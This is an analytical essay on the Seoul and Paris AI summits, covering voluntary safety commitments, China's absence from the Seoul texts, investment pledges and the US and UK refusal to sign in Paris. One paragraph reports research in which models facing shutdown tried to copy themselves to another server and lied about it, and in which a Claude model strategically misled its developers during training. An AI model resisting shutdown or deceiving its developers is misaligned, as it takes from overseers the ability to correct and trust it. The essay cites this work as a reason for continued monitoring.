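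In the example, the company makes every important judgement. It chose the figure of "twice as many", designed the trial and decided when the safeguards were good enough. A rival could set the line at five times as many and release the same model without breaking its promise. Under the Commitments, companies should seek input from their home governments on thresholds, but again only "as appropriate". Yi Zeng, the Chinese scientist who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley Park, raised this problem when he welcomed the Commitments and said that thresholds "need to be interoperable". The ministers' plan for shared thresholds was meant to address the same problem. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out together where risks become severe.

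Most of the statements the UK government collected for its announcement were favourable. Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was excited that so many parties had agreed to set "red lines". Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but said voluntary commitments would "obviously" need regulation alongside them.

He already had reason to be cautious. *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly's article on the companies' promises, cited a Politico report from late April that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let the British institute test their models before release, but three had yet to provide access. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the new promises close to the best possible on paper but questioned whether they would matter, because hardly anyone read the frameworks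 companies had already published or checked whether they were being followed. This is probably the more serious objection, since a voluntary promise can affect a company's behaviour only if somebody notices when the company breaks it.

### China's missing endorsement

China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but endorsed none of the three government texts in Seoul. Its absence from the leaders' declaration and the annex is weak evidence of its views, because the organisers had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as at Bletchley Park. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is stronger evidence, because China took part in person and joined the ministers' discussions on safety, according to the UK government. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications,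 lists 19 governments as the main participants that day. China is the only one of them that did not adopt the statement.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a research organisation, wrote that Chinese representatives signed ministerial and business statements in Seoul. But China is not on the British or Japanese list for the Ministerial Statement, and MLex reported on the day, in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), that China was present but not part of the agreements.

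No public explanation from the Chinese government is known, and neither the British nor the Japanese account gives a reason. The ministers said they were building on priorities discussed the day before, at a session to which China had not been invited, and China may have been unwilling to endorse that session's conclusions. It may also have objected to common thresholds or to a plan that relied on cooperation between mostly Western safety institutes. Or the change may reflect the recovery in Chinese confidence that Clifford noticed in the months after Bletchley Park, although he was not talking about the Seoul statement. Without an explanation from China, there is no good way to choose among these possibilities.

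Chinese companies and researchers took part despite the government's decision. Zhipu.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University welcomed the participation of Chinese firms. The Commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, so Zhipu.ai was to seek advice on its thresholds, where appropriate, from the Chinese government, which had not joined the plan to develop shared thresholds.

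### Reactions to the wider agenda

South Korean coverage treated the wider agenda as a success. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* called the consensus on innovation and inclusiveness, as well as safety, the summit's biggest achievement. Some in the industry welcomed the shift because they thought the first summit had focused too much on remote dangers. Andrew Ng, an American AI researcher and entrepreneur, spoke at the AI Global Forum in favour of regulating applications of AI instead of the technology itself. His newsletter's report, *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, noted with approval that the discussions there were at least as much about promoting innovation as about "hypothetical risks".

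Even the companies that signed the Commitments viewed the agenda differently. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, was encouraged that the British government and the industry had paid more attention since Bletchley Park to pressing concerns such as misinformation, data security and bias. Tom Lue of Google DeepMind thought the agreement showed "the value of focused international Safety Summits".

Critics argued that the new topics diluted what had made the first summit stand out among many diplomatic meetings on AI, and Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS thought this criticism had "some merit". The Seoul Declaration gives the criticism some support, because leaders promised in it to work with the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. The British organisers had left the wider harms to several of these bodies, and a summit that takes up the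 same subjects needs some other reason to exist. Attendance and news coverage also fell, though Allen and Adamson thought this was to be expected of an event its hosts had billed as a "mini summit". They still counted the spread of safety institutes and the agreement to connect them as substantial results.

The Ministerial Statement gives less support to the fear that a broader agenda would dilute safety. It has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Under innovation, ministers encouraged small firms' access to AI resources, the use of AI in public services, and low-power chips. Under inclusivity, they supported education, linguistic diversity and a larger role for developing countries. They set no deadlines for these goals, while both items they wanted before the Paris summit, the threshold proposals and the final version of Bengio's report, concerned safety.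 The new subjects may have made it easier for governments such as Kenya's and Indonesia's to endorse a plan about frontier risk, though there is no direct evidence of such a bargain.

In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, other critics, including experts and civil-society groups, welcomed the expansion of safety research but thought the summit was still too narrow in whom it included and which risks it prioritized. Governments had added "inclusivity" to the agenda six months after the unions complained about the Bletchley guest list, but the word mainly referred to who would benefit from AI, and much less to who would have a say in decisions.

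French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the next summit. Allen and Adamson expected talent, infrastructure and investment to be more prominent.

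## Paris, February 2025: public benefit and investment come first

French officials renamed the third summit the AI Action Summit long before it took place. CSIS already used the "new title" in its analysis of the Seoul meeting of 21–22 May 2024, though it is unclear exactly when the French chose it. In March 2024, President Emmanuel Macron asked Anne Bouverot, an engineer and business executive, to organise the event. According to the French association for the United Nations (AFNU, 2025), five contact groups worked from that summer on five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and the global governance of AI.

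France had therefore moved safety away from the centre of the agenda about five months before Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. His vice-president, JD Vance, warned leaders in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, but the French had drawn up the agenda the year before, so his speech can't have been the reason for it.

### Why France wanted a different agenda

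Bouverot explained the new name on the Washington AI Network (2024), an American podcast, on 19 July 2024. She thought safety had "a tendency to focus on the risks" and so discouraged people from taking the initiative. "Action" was meant to show, after two summits, that governments were not meeting just for the sake of it.

Bouverot also wanted no further voluntary commitments from companies. When the interviewer remarked that "voluntary" basically means nobody is checking, she agreed and proposed setting standards and publishing how each company measures up to them. Governments would keep their national-security tests secret, but tests of privacy, speed or ability in a given language should be public. Her proposal was a reasonable response to the main weakness of the Seoul promises, but applying it to severe risks would have taken a lot of work, and she showed little wish to spend the summit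 on those risks. She asked what talk of frontier models would mean to citizens around the world, and said she would rather discuss how AI could help detect cancers or change education.

Five days later, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) concluded that France had already "deprioritized" the risks that Britain had put first. Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found clues to French thinking in a report by a government-appointed commission that Bouverot had co-chaired. The commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. It suspected that warnings about them were helping to justify barriers to entry that would keep AI in the hands of the dominant companies, most of them American. It cited an American order that required providers of computing power to tell the US government when foreigners trained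 powerful models. The commission saw this as an attempt to slow down foreign competitors and make economic espionage easier. Pouget pointed out that Washington had also imposed reporting requirements on American AI companies.

The commission preferred to emphasise other risks, including concentrated power over AI systems, disrupted work and the erasure of languages and cultures. These are serious concerns, but France also had commercial reasons for putting them first. Its best-known AI company, Mistral AI, relies heavily on open models, and the French government had tried to weaken the EU's new rules on powerful models before voting for them. Pouget warned that France would have to convince other countries it was not simply protecting its own would-be champions. At a hearing five days before the summit, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), Bouverot told French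 deputies that the summit had a clear economic objective, which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

### A much larger meeting, with India as co-chair

India co-chaired the summit, and its officials took part in the preparations. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes the governance working group they chaired for India and France. The group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations, and it met for seven months. At the summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for access to AI for everyone, especially in the Global South.

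India's role suited Bouverot's favourite theme, public-interest AI, by which she meant helping people in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and parts of Europe get the computing power, data and practical training to build something of their own. She expected most jobs to change and only some to disappear, so she saw retraining and talks with unions as the main tasks. The innovation and culture theme covered AI's effect on the creative industries, according to USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a summary from a US–India business forum.

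The French programme covered safety under trust, one of its five themes. It did not mention loss of control, which had been central at Bletchley Park. Because sessions ran in parallel, nobody could follow all five themes.

The meeting was far larger than the one at Bletchley Park, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to Laura Caroli's *France’s AI Action Summit* for CSIS. Caroli thought the size made consensus much harder but helped France attract interest and investment. The summit came at the end of a week of events, which the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) set out in advance. Scientists met on 6 and 7 February, and cultural events followed at the weekend. Officials, executives, researchers and artists attended a forum at the Grand Palais on 10 February, and heads of state and government met on 11 February. Companies and investors held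 a "Business Day" the same day at Station F, a large centre for start-ups.

### Safety in the Paris statement

In the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, governments affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation without market concentration;
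- good effects on work and labour markets;
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet;
- better coordination of international governance.

Governments attached some action to most of these. A group of founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI and widen access. Governments welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use, a topic no earlier summit had discussed, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start two United Nations projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. They adopted no specific measure on market concentration, which had greatly worried the French commission. CSIS judged the concrete actions "comparatively few".

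The passage on safety has three sentences in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Governments first accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They then commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits as "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. Finally, they promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

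The statement generously praises past work, but the only risk that governments promised to keep working on was the risk to the reliability of information, which the British had deliberately left out of their summit's aims. The statement does not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm, biological weapons, loss of control, the safety institutes or the International AI Safety Report. It also does not include the threshold proposals that ministers in Seoul had wanted ready for Paris, or refer to the plan to produce them.

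The official documents do not mention severe harm from the most capable models or promise to address it. They do use the word "safety" several times, so Caroli's statement that the concept seemed to have disappeared from them is slightly too strong.

The plans for later meetings reflect the same shift. Governments said they looked forward to a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the UN's AI for Good summit. They did not name the next meeting in their own series, although India was already expected to host it. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to the summits and relying on existing international bodies instead.

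China, absent from the Seoul texts, endorsed the statement, while the United States and Britain declined. The European Union and the African Union Commission are listed alongside the 58 countries. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the number of countries at 61, so a few governments may have joined late. The UN, the OECD and some private organisations, such as the AI company Hugging Face, also endorsed the statement. These endorsements were unusual for a summit text and are another sign that the organisers wanted a broad coalition more than a demanding agreement.

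### How much of the money was new

Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the summit to announce investments that had little to do with its statement. These were the largest figures to come out of Paris, and they tended to involve less public spending than they seemed to.

| Announcement | Amount | Who was to provide it | What had been announced before |
|---|---|---|---|
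| Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI | $400 million | Governments, philanthropies and companies | The plan for a foundation, with a larger budget |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | No sum announced | – | The plan for a coalition |
| Investment in France | €109 billion | Private companies and investors, many of them foreign | A data centre project backed by the United Arab Emirates, worth €30–50 billion |
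| InvestAI, a European Union initiative | €200 billion | €150 billion from companies and investors, €50 billion from the European Commission | The private share, which belonged to a separate business initiative |

Macron announced the €109 billion on 9 February, the eve of the summit. Managers, a Tunisian business magazine, reported that the money would come from private companies over the following years, and that Macron compared it with Stargate, an American plan to invest at least $500 billion in AI infrastructure. The Emirati project, already public by 6 February, made up between a quarter and a half of the total, depending on its final size. Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, was to provide another €20 billion. So the pledges were evidence that investors found France attractive, but they did not commit the French state to spend anything like that sum.

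The European figure of €200 billion combined €150 billion pledged by more than 60 companies and investors through the AI Champions initiative with €50 billion from the Commission. Three-quarters of what some commentators called a €200 billion fund was therefore business plans rather than Commission money. Within InvestAI, €20 billion was for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.

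The foundation and the coalition were the main new institutions. The foundation, Current AI, was to pay for open-source tools and public datasets, for instance in languages that existing models handle badly. Its backers included the governments of France, Germany, India, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. At the hearing on 5 February, the committee chairman had spoken of €2.5 billion over five years, so the foundation started with less than a sixth of what deputies had been led to expect. Its endowment was also less than 0.5% of the French investment pledges, though datasets cost far less than data centres.

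France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union led the Coalition for Sustainable AI. It had the support of 11 countries, five international organisations and 37 technology companies, including Nvidia and IBM. Its first job was to agree on how to measure AI's environmental impact. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face explained that this was needed because companies often don't disclose how long they trained a model, and data centre operators don't publish the energy use of their chips, so nobody has all the numbers.

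Macron also used the summit for domestic policy. He announced the third phase of France's national AI strategy there, as the French state auditor, the Cour des comptes (2025), recorded. In his speech at the Grand Palais, he told investors that France had plenty of nuclear power for data centres, and he answered Trump's slogan about drilling for oil with his own, "plug baby, plug". He also called on the EU to simplify its regulation.

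### The safety report and the side events

Yoshua Bengio's group published the first full International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit. Participants were due to discuss it under the theme of trust. About a hundred experts contributed to it, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD supported the project.

The report had a small place on the programme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended the summit, wrote in a RUSI commentary that the organisers had relegated discussion of it to "a back room". Caroli remembered Bengio as "omnipresent", but at the side events, where some talks dealt specifically with loss of control.

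Caroli found that many companies had kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but none presented its framework at the summit, where they preferred to show new products. Ó hÉigeartaigh described participants hastily arranging their own presentations on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city.

The French government was still working on AI safety at home. A week before the summit, it announced INESIA, an institute for evaluating AI. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) described it as the equivalent of an AI safety institute. At the summit itself, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox backed a new safety project called ROOST, an organisation that develops free tools for detecting child sexual abuse material online. This work is valuable, but it is very different from what the British hosts had meant by AI safety.

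### Did Paris fail on safety?

CSIS reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the statement because it found the text extremely vague. Before the summit, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that safety looked downgraded. He suspected that France wanted to assure companies they would face no obligations if they did business there.

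Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, writing that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". He cared about the Bletchley process and admitted that he and many of his colleagues had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing, so some of his criticism reflects disappointment. But he also noticed little discussion of the harms AI was already doing. If he was right, the organisers had not simply shifted attention from distant dangers to present ones.

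Bouverot defended the change before the summit. Asked about systems that escape human control, she said, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought the British summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, during "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that the world had since moved on. She had some support from researchers. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had attended the Bletchley Park summit, thought its focus on existential risk was "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face doubted that policymakers could take any specific action now based on such warnings.

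The claim that there was "no evidence" was too strong, even in February 2025. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published results from a fictional scenario in which several leading models faced being shut down. Some tried to copy themselves to a new server and sometimes gave deceptive answers when researchers asked about it. That same month, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a test in which a version of Anthropic's model Claude strategically misled its developers during training. The experiments did not show that anyone was in danger, since the shutdown scenario was artificial and the attempts to copy failed, but they showed that a model could behave this way, which is a good reason to keep monitoring for it.

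Bengio thought such results made loss of control too serious to dismiss, and argued for precaution even without a scientific consensus. He also supported the French aim of spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries, so he did not see that aim as competing with precaution. Bouverot said that France wanted to work from whatever consensus scientists had reached, which is a sensible rule for a government. Bengio's report tried to set out that consensus, so by Bouverot's rule it deserved a more prominent place at the summit.

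The wider agenda satisfied some of the people who worried about jobs, energy and corporate power. A member of the steering committee, writing in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, praised the broad range of advice the organisers had sought. Nabiha Syed of Mozilla thought that public-interest AI had taken centre stage, according to Digital Journal. But Digital Journal also reported that the summit had generally avoided discussing the disruption of work and that the power of the largest companies "lingered in the background".

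Others were harsher. The heads of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, supported public-interest AI but expected it to fail unless governments also confronted a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants" (*Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*). They also objected that the promised productivity gains relied on devaluing and displacing workers. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI, warned that these gains could make AI another source of inequality. On energy, more than 100 civil-society groups had asked for a phase-out of fossil fuels and limits on computing, according to Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit*. Macron's offer of nuclear electricity addressed the first request better than the second, because he was inviting companies to build more data centres.

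Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found a consensus that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI, along with worry that leading politicians and companies were pushing for deregulation. This seems about right. France had good reason to put work, energy and access on the agenda, and it brought in countries that had previously had little say. But it didn't have to push Bengio's report and the companies' frameworks to the margins, since a summit with more than 1,000 participants and five parallel themes had space for a serious session on both.

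Ó hÉigeartaigh nevertheless advised against returning the next summit to the aims of Bletchley Park. He thought a single meeting on extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth would weaken the discussion of all three. He also thought work on severe risks needed its own channels, with fewer countries and more technical experts.

Others had set the French an easier test. In January, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, had called for a secure future for the series, the attendance of senior officials from both the United States and China, and progress on existing promises. It suggested that securing old commitments might matter more than strengthening them, which was close to Bouverot's offer in July to take stock. India took on the next summit, and Vance and the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, both came to Paris. But the review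 of earlier promises mostly took place in hotels, and Vance left without endorsing the statement.

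## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement on 11 February 2025. British officials said it was too vague and did not go far enough on national security. American officials gave no public reason, although Vice-President JD Vance had told the summit that morning that governments were already too cautious about AI. Much of the news coverage treated the two refusals as a single event, but the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors in England and Wales, wrote that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons".

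### Vance's case against a safety agenda

On his first foreign trip as vice-president, Vance recalled that "AI safety" had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He said meetings about new technology tended to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and argued for the opposite attitude to AI because it could do so much for jobs, healthcare, national security and free expression. The Spectator's *Read* led with his blunter claim that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

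This argument depends on delay being worse than haste. That may well be true for most uses of AI, but it does not address the concern governments raised at Bletchley Park, that a technology they expected to be mostly beneficial could also cause a few very severe harms. Someone could accept everything Vance said about growth and still want an AI laboratory to check, before releasing a model, whether it would help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

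Vance also argued that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". A rule that makes every developer hire lawyers and auditors costs a large company a small share of its revenue but may cost a start-up most of its money. The rule protects the large company from competition, even if legislators wrote it for another purpose. He said that under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, smaller firms had to pay endless legal costs or risk massive fines, and some had blocked European users instead. He promised that American law would keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field.

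The French commission that Anne Bouverot had co-chaired held a similar suspicion, but the incumbents it worried about were mostly American. The argument is strongest against rules that apply to every business and much weaker against the safety measures from the earlier summits, because those concerned only the developers of the most capable models, many of which are incumbents. A start-up selling an appointment-booking assistant, for example, had made no commitments in Seoul. Jeni Tennison, who runs the British non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that Vance was championing new competitors and a voice for workers while opposing the regulation needed to secure both.

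He also criticised the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, for making companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online, but said that stopping adults from reading an opinion was quite different. He said that some foreign governments were reportedly considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that the United States "cannot and will not accept" this.

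Neither the GDPR nor the Digital Services Act is primarily a law about AI, and the Paris statement imposed no rules on companies. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, academics said the statement left room for countries to regulate AI differently. This part of the speech therefore makes more sense as a warning to the EU than as a criticism of the statement. Vance also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it, so he was not rejecting international rules altogether.

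President Macron replied in his closing address, after Vance had left. He said he also favoured cutting red tape, but argued that people would reject AI as unreliable unless regulation gave them reason to trust it (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU planned to reduce bureaucratic hurdles. The two sides still disagreed about how much regulation AI needed, but they were closer on deregulation than the tone of the speeches suggested.

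Vance's harshest passage was about authoritarian states. He did not name China, but the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away, according to a Guardian report reprinted as the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Vance said that hostile foreign adversaries had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", according to the extract in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He compared AI from such states to the cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment they had exported, and warned that a country that partnered with them would chain itself to "an authoritarian master". The month before, the Chinese company DeepSeek had made a new reasoning model freely available, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by 17 per cent. Some of the governments listening to Vance could therefore see Chinese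 AI as a serious alternative to American products.

In this passage Vance took the dangers of AI seriously, but he attributed them to the governments that control the technology. He proposed that the most powerful systems be built in the United States with American chips, and that other countries choose the United States as their partner. This could help against foreign surveillance or propaganda, but it would not address loss of control, which is a danger no matter who owns the system.

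The statement that the United States did not sign already included some of what Vance wanted. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four priorities from his speech: keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and pursuing a "pro-worker" path to growth. The Oxford academics pointed out that the statement included similar government commitments on work.

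American business groups and free-market researchers liked the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of European-style precaution, and Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits on safety. Both somewhat overstated how much was left for the speech to change, since France had moved the summit away from safety well before Vance arrived.

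### What the Americans reportedly disliked in the text

Reuters reported on the day that the United States had not immediately explained its decision, and the Law Gazette later wrote that the US had declined to give its reasons. No official explanation has appeared since, so the following account relies on press reports and inference.

According to CSIS, American officials reportedly objected to the statement's heavy emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This is plausible because the new administration was hostile to diversity programmes at home, and the statement's title included the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". Tennison was not surprised that the administration would refuse to commit to more inclusive and equitable AI. Neither she nor the observers who speculated about the diversity language claimed to know what American negotiators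 had said.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI cites a more specific report from The Times, which said the United States had stipulated that the statement should not refer to existential risk, the environmental impacts of AI or the United Nations. If so, only one of the three demands was met. The final text does not mention existential risk, but governments did endorse work on AI's energy use and reaffirmed their support for two UN projects. On this account, the United States probably declined to sign because of the wording on the environment and the UN, not the wording on safety, since hardly any of that remained.

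It is less clear that American pressure explains the silence on existential risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thought that the French did not deserve all the blame, because the American government was demanding that nobody talk about the subject. But a draft had leaked by the first morning of the summit, before The Times published its report, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found in it only "the most cursory allusion" to the aims of Bletchley Park. The Council of the European Union had sent member states the text for adoption on 7 February, before the summit opened. The Americans may have made their demand earlier in the negotiations, but it is at least as likely that they were asking the French to leave out something the French had never wanted to include.

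### What the British government said

Downing Street's explanation developed over the day. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders declaration at AI summit* reported that, while talks in Paris continued, the prime minister's spokesman would not comment on them and said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives" in its national interest. An early version of the BBC News report quoted Downing Street as saying that it "hadn't been able to agree all parts" of the declaration.

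BBC News' *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported two reasons for Britain's refusal. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" and the challenge AI poses to national security.

These explanations are not quite the same. A government that could not agree to all parts of a text presumably objects to something in it, but the official reasons were about what the text left out. The minister responsible for AI also said there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with", according to *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025). In the quoted remark, she did not say which areas, and her colleagues in the House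 of Lords were no more specific.

The day after the summit, the government was asked in a written question whether it intended to propose amendments. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied two weeks later, repeating the two reasons without mentioning any amendment (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). According to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, Baroness Kramer asked him on 29 April which words the government had wanted to remove, and he offered to write to her with "the precise details". In July another peer raised the refusal, and the minister Twycross (2025) replied by letter with the same two reasons, in almost the same words as in February.

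The complaint about governance was fair, because in the statement governments supported a UN dialogue, a UN scientific panel and several other forums without explaining how these would divide the work among themselves or with the summits. But Britain had endorsed the texts of the early British summits, which also left this question open.

The complaint about national security is harder to assess because the phrase can mean at least two things, and the spokesperson did not say which was meant. It may refer to military AI. In that case, Britain would have been asking for something that its own summit had left out, since a note at the top of the Paris statement limits the statement to civil uses "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Or it may refer to civilian models that could help someone carry out a cyber-attack or make a weapon. The objection would then be accurate, because governments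 had expressed particular concern about such risks at Bletchley Park and did not mention them in Paris.

Britain did join the summit's Coalition for Sustainable AI and back its statement on cybersecurity, the prime minister's spokesperson told reporters. But *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter, reported that neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's separate statements on work and on military AI. The first encouraged safeguards for workers' rights and a fair distribution of the gains from AI. The second called for restrictions on fully autonomous military systems, and only 26 countries agreed to it. A government worried about AI and national security might have had an interest in the second statement, but it might also have refused to sign because it did not want to restrict its own forces.

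### Did Britain follow the United States?

The most common suspicion was that Britain had sided with Washington. Before the refusal was confirmed, there were reports that Britain would not sign because the United States had raised concerns about the wording. Britain also had reason to avoid a disagreement, because President Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect British exports. The BBC understood that London would not immediately retaliate. Tennison could not tell whether the British government disliked any particular part of the statement or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

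Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson said, adding that the decision concerned the national interest and the balance between opportunity and security. The next day Alex Norris, the communities minister, also said that the government had decided on the basis of what was best for the British people, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’*. These denials are weak evidence, since any government would have said the same whether or not it was following an ally. Asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the prime minister's spokesperson also said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position" on the declaration. But Britain had worked with the French throughout the preparations, and the press had already reported American objections, so it would be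 surprising if nobody in the British delegation had known about them.

Some evidence points the other way. Britain joined a coalition on sustainable AI, which would have been a strange choice for a government that shared the reported American dislike of environmental language. In the UK Government's *FST letter on AI governance*, from around the time of the summit, ministers also said they were committed to cooperation through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. They noted that Britain had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, alongside the EU and the United States, then under President Biden. So Britain did not share the objections that the press attributed to Washington, but it could still have withheld its signature to avoid leaving its ally alone.

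A second explanation is that the refusal fitted the government's plans for economic growth. On 13 January the government had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for using AI to raise productivity and improve public services. The Oxford academics think Britain refused partly to align with the United States and partly because of a policy preference it already had. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that many saw the refusal as a reversal for the Labour Party, which had planned to regulate AI.

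Growth policy was not a strong reason for Britain to refuse this particular statement, though it may explain the government's general attitude. The statement was non-binding and included innovation among its priorities. France had drafted it, signed it and used the same summit to attract €109 billion in private investment. Britain had also not formally given up on regulation. In April, Vallance told the Lords that the government remained committed to legislation and would open a consultation later that year on the newest and most advanced models. The refusal could have served as a signal to American investors, but that would again make relations with the United States the explanation.

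Neowin's *US and UK refuse to join global declaration on trustworthy AI* quoted an unnamed British government source who found the language "too restrictive". This suggests a dislike of regulation and would contradict the official complaint that the declaration lacked clarity. Neowin credited the Guardian, but the early Guardian report in the Irish Examiner does not contain it, so the quotation is weak evidence.

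The British government may also have meant what it said. Its complaint matched criticism from people who had no interest in defending it. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the statement failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits". *Leaked*, an article about the draft in the AI policy publication Transformer, made the same point about the promises from Bletchley Park and Seoul. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who represented Britain in Paris, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", so concern about severe risks had not disappeared from the cabinet. Within days the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which at least fits an emphasis on national security.

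But governments routinely endorse weak texts that they largely agree with, and Britain had done so in Seoul. If it wanted to protest that the safety work was disappearing, it could have asked what had become of the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned to propose before Paris, but there is no public record that it did. Michael Birtwistle, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with in the statement, and the government's later answers to Parliament did not clarify this.

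The most probable account combines two of these explanations. British officials seem to have found the text genuinely disappointing, so they lost little by refusing it, while signing without the United States would have done some diplomatic harm. Had the United States signed, Britain would probably have endorsed the statement and complained about it. This is an inference from the timing and from Britain's earlier willingness to sign vague texts, and papers from the negotiations could overturn it.

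### Lost credibility and other reactions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, made the most widely quoted criticism. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said that the refusal could damage Britain's "hard-won credibility" as a leading country on safe and ethical AI. Britain had earned much of that credibility by starting the summits, and most of their participants accepted the text it refused.

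Dudfield's main concern was misinformation. He wanted the government to act more boldly against AI-generated falsehoods that could damage public health and disrupt democracy, and he did not want technology companies to decide how to label them. The Paris statement included a promise of further work on that problem, so Full Fact had much more reason to want Britain's signature than someone worried mainly about biological weapons or loss of control. The dispute over credibility was partly the old dispute over what safety should cover, because people's views on the signature depended on which risks they wanted the summit to address.

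Adam Leon Smith of BCS, Britain's professional body for IT, cited a survey in which 88% of technology experts thought it important for the country to lead on global ethical standards. He put less weight on the declaration itself, saying that the richest countries would have to work together with or without one.

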